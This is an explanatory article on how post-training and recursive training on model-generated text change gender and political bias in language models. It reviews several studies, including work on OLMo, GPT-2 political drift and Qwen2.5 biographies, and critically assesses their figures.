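Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed stereotype scores only slightly, but post-trained versions of OLMo 7B and Olmo 3 write about women far more often than the base models do. Both findings can be right, because women can appear more often overall without much change in how jobs rank by their share of women.

In Olmo 3, the odds that a worker was a woman rose to 3.14 times those of the base model. The table multiplies the odds by the same amount for three imaginary jobs.

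| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 14% |
| Engineer | 25% | 51% |
| Nurse | 85% | 95% |

The ranking is unchanged, and the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 108 times the odds that a carpenter is. But the same shift brings carpenters closer to an even split, almost balances engineers and makes nurses more skewed, which an average over the three jobs would not show.

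Many sentence pairs would not detect such a shift. In the "lazy" and "diligent" example, both sentences are about Italy. If post-training made a model write about Italy twice as often, both sentences would become more probable and the comparison would stay the same. Similarly, a pair that describes a woman in two different ways would not detect a change in how often the model writes about women.

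Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly the models preferred the stereotypical wording. For stereotypes about professions, post-training increased the preference by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but reduced it by 9% in Llama 3.2. In all three, gender stereotypes remained the strongest on average, followed by those about professions and race.

They then looked for changes inside the models. They disrupted the numbers that represent the word both sentences share, which weakened the preference. Then they restored the original internal values at one point at a time to see which ones brought it back. Values copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own values did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training seems to have left most of the mechanism behind these stereotypes in place, at least in models with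 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Preference training could produce a shift across all jobs. Common methods rest on a formula in which training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another:

new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/β)

Δr is how much higher the first kind of answer scores, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and stories about women score just 0.02 higher than stories about men, the odds that a story is about a woman rise by 22%. In Olmo 3, the odds rose by 20% between fine-tuning and the next stage. Stories about women could score higher even if raters don't prefer women as such, because those stories might be better written or contain less violence.

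The real shifts were less uniform. In OLMo 7B, women's share rose far more among scientists than among builders, so tuning also changed part of the ranking. Yahia and colleagues tested different models, and nobody has yet measured both the shares and the sentence-pair scores in the same checkpoints.

### Training on a model's own output

Machine-written text is becoming more common on the web, and developers also train on it deliberately, so one model's output can become the next model's training text. Small exaggerations can then build up. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a corpus are men, every model learns its training text perfectly, and each generates the next corpus at a temperature of 0.7. Over five generations, the share of men rises to 77%, 85%, 92%, 97% and 99%.

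Each round changes the baseline. The engineers in the fifth model's output are only 2 points more male than those in the text it learned from, which is the skew that model added. They are 29 points more male than those in the original corpus, which is the skew all five models together added. Mixing in original text slows the drift. If half of every new corpus comes from the original, the share of men settles at about 86%, but if only a tenth does, it climbs to about 99%.

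Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this steady drift, but rare groups can still disappear by chance. If women are 2% of the people in an occupation and a model writes 50 stories about it, there is a 36% chance that none of the stories will be about a woman. If none is, a new model that learned about the occupation only from those stories would have no example of a woman in it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, ran such a loop with GPT-2 and American political news. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had it write a synthetic version of each article. They trained the next model on those synthetic versions and continued for ten rounds. They then used a classifier to measure the political lean of the output.

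The classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any of this training and 53.7% after GPT-2 was trained on the balanced articles. The figure peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

The share of right-leaning articles was 34 points higher in the sixth-round output than in the original articles, but 20 of those points were there before any model had trained on synthetic text. The other 14 points were added over six rounds, or a little over 2 points per round. A typical model in the chain therefore amplified the lean of its own training text only slightly.

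The decoding method probably contributed to the skew. GPT-2 wrote the articles with a deterministic rule, which always gives the same continuation for a given prompt and removes the variety that sampling would keep. The text also became so repetitive that the classifier may not have been reliable. Part of one tenth-round article repeats "the president" over and over, and the classifier gave that article a 58% chance of being right-leaning.

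Two safeguards worked well in this experiment. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, 41.9% of the output was right-leaning after ten rounds. When they kept all the earlier training sets, the figure was 42.7%.

A second experiment started with articles from centrist outlets only. Even with 10% real articles in every round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The paper describes this as a failure to prevent amplification, but the original articles were all centrist, so the output was moving closer to the original corpus. The later rounds amplified bias only relative to the synthetic text of the rounds before them.

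Wang and colleagues argue that bias and declining quality have separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed with political lean, 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality, and 389 were in both sets. But two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap suggests that the sets are unrelated, not that they are separate inside the model.

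*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes a similar loop with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and short professional biographies. The main measure is the gap between genders in how accurately the model identifies a person's profession, averaged over 28 professions with more weight on large gaps. The gap was 13.2 percentage points after training on human biographies. It was 19.4 points after five rounds in which the model continued biographies from their first 30 tokens and then trained on the results. For nurses, the gap in favor of women grew from 9 points to 43.

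The rise depended on the method, although the paper describes it as consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. When each round restarted from an earlier model and continued real openings, the gap jumped to 17.5 points in the first round and was 17.9 in the fifth, which looks like a one-time effect of synthetic text rather than one that compounds.

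The paper also reports that bias grew before the models' quality declined, but the evidence for this is mixed. In every version of the loop, the models got better at predicting text, which is one sign of quality. However, the researchers measured this on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% over the five rounds in which the gap widened to 19.4 points. In the first of those rounds, though, the gap grew by 2.7 points while the test score hardly changed.

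The direction of drift can vary with the model. GPT-2 moved to the right, but *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports a left-wing lean in chains of small models trained on political tweets. The lean seemed slightly stronger in chains built from Falcon3-1B and weaker in those built from Llama-3.2-1B.

A feedback loop does not always increase bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes image classifiers that label some of their own future training data. The bias grew less when the first classifier's confidence was closer to its real accuracy. In some runs where the classifier labelled half of the new images, the bias shrank as the dataset grew.
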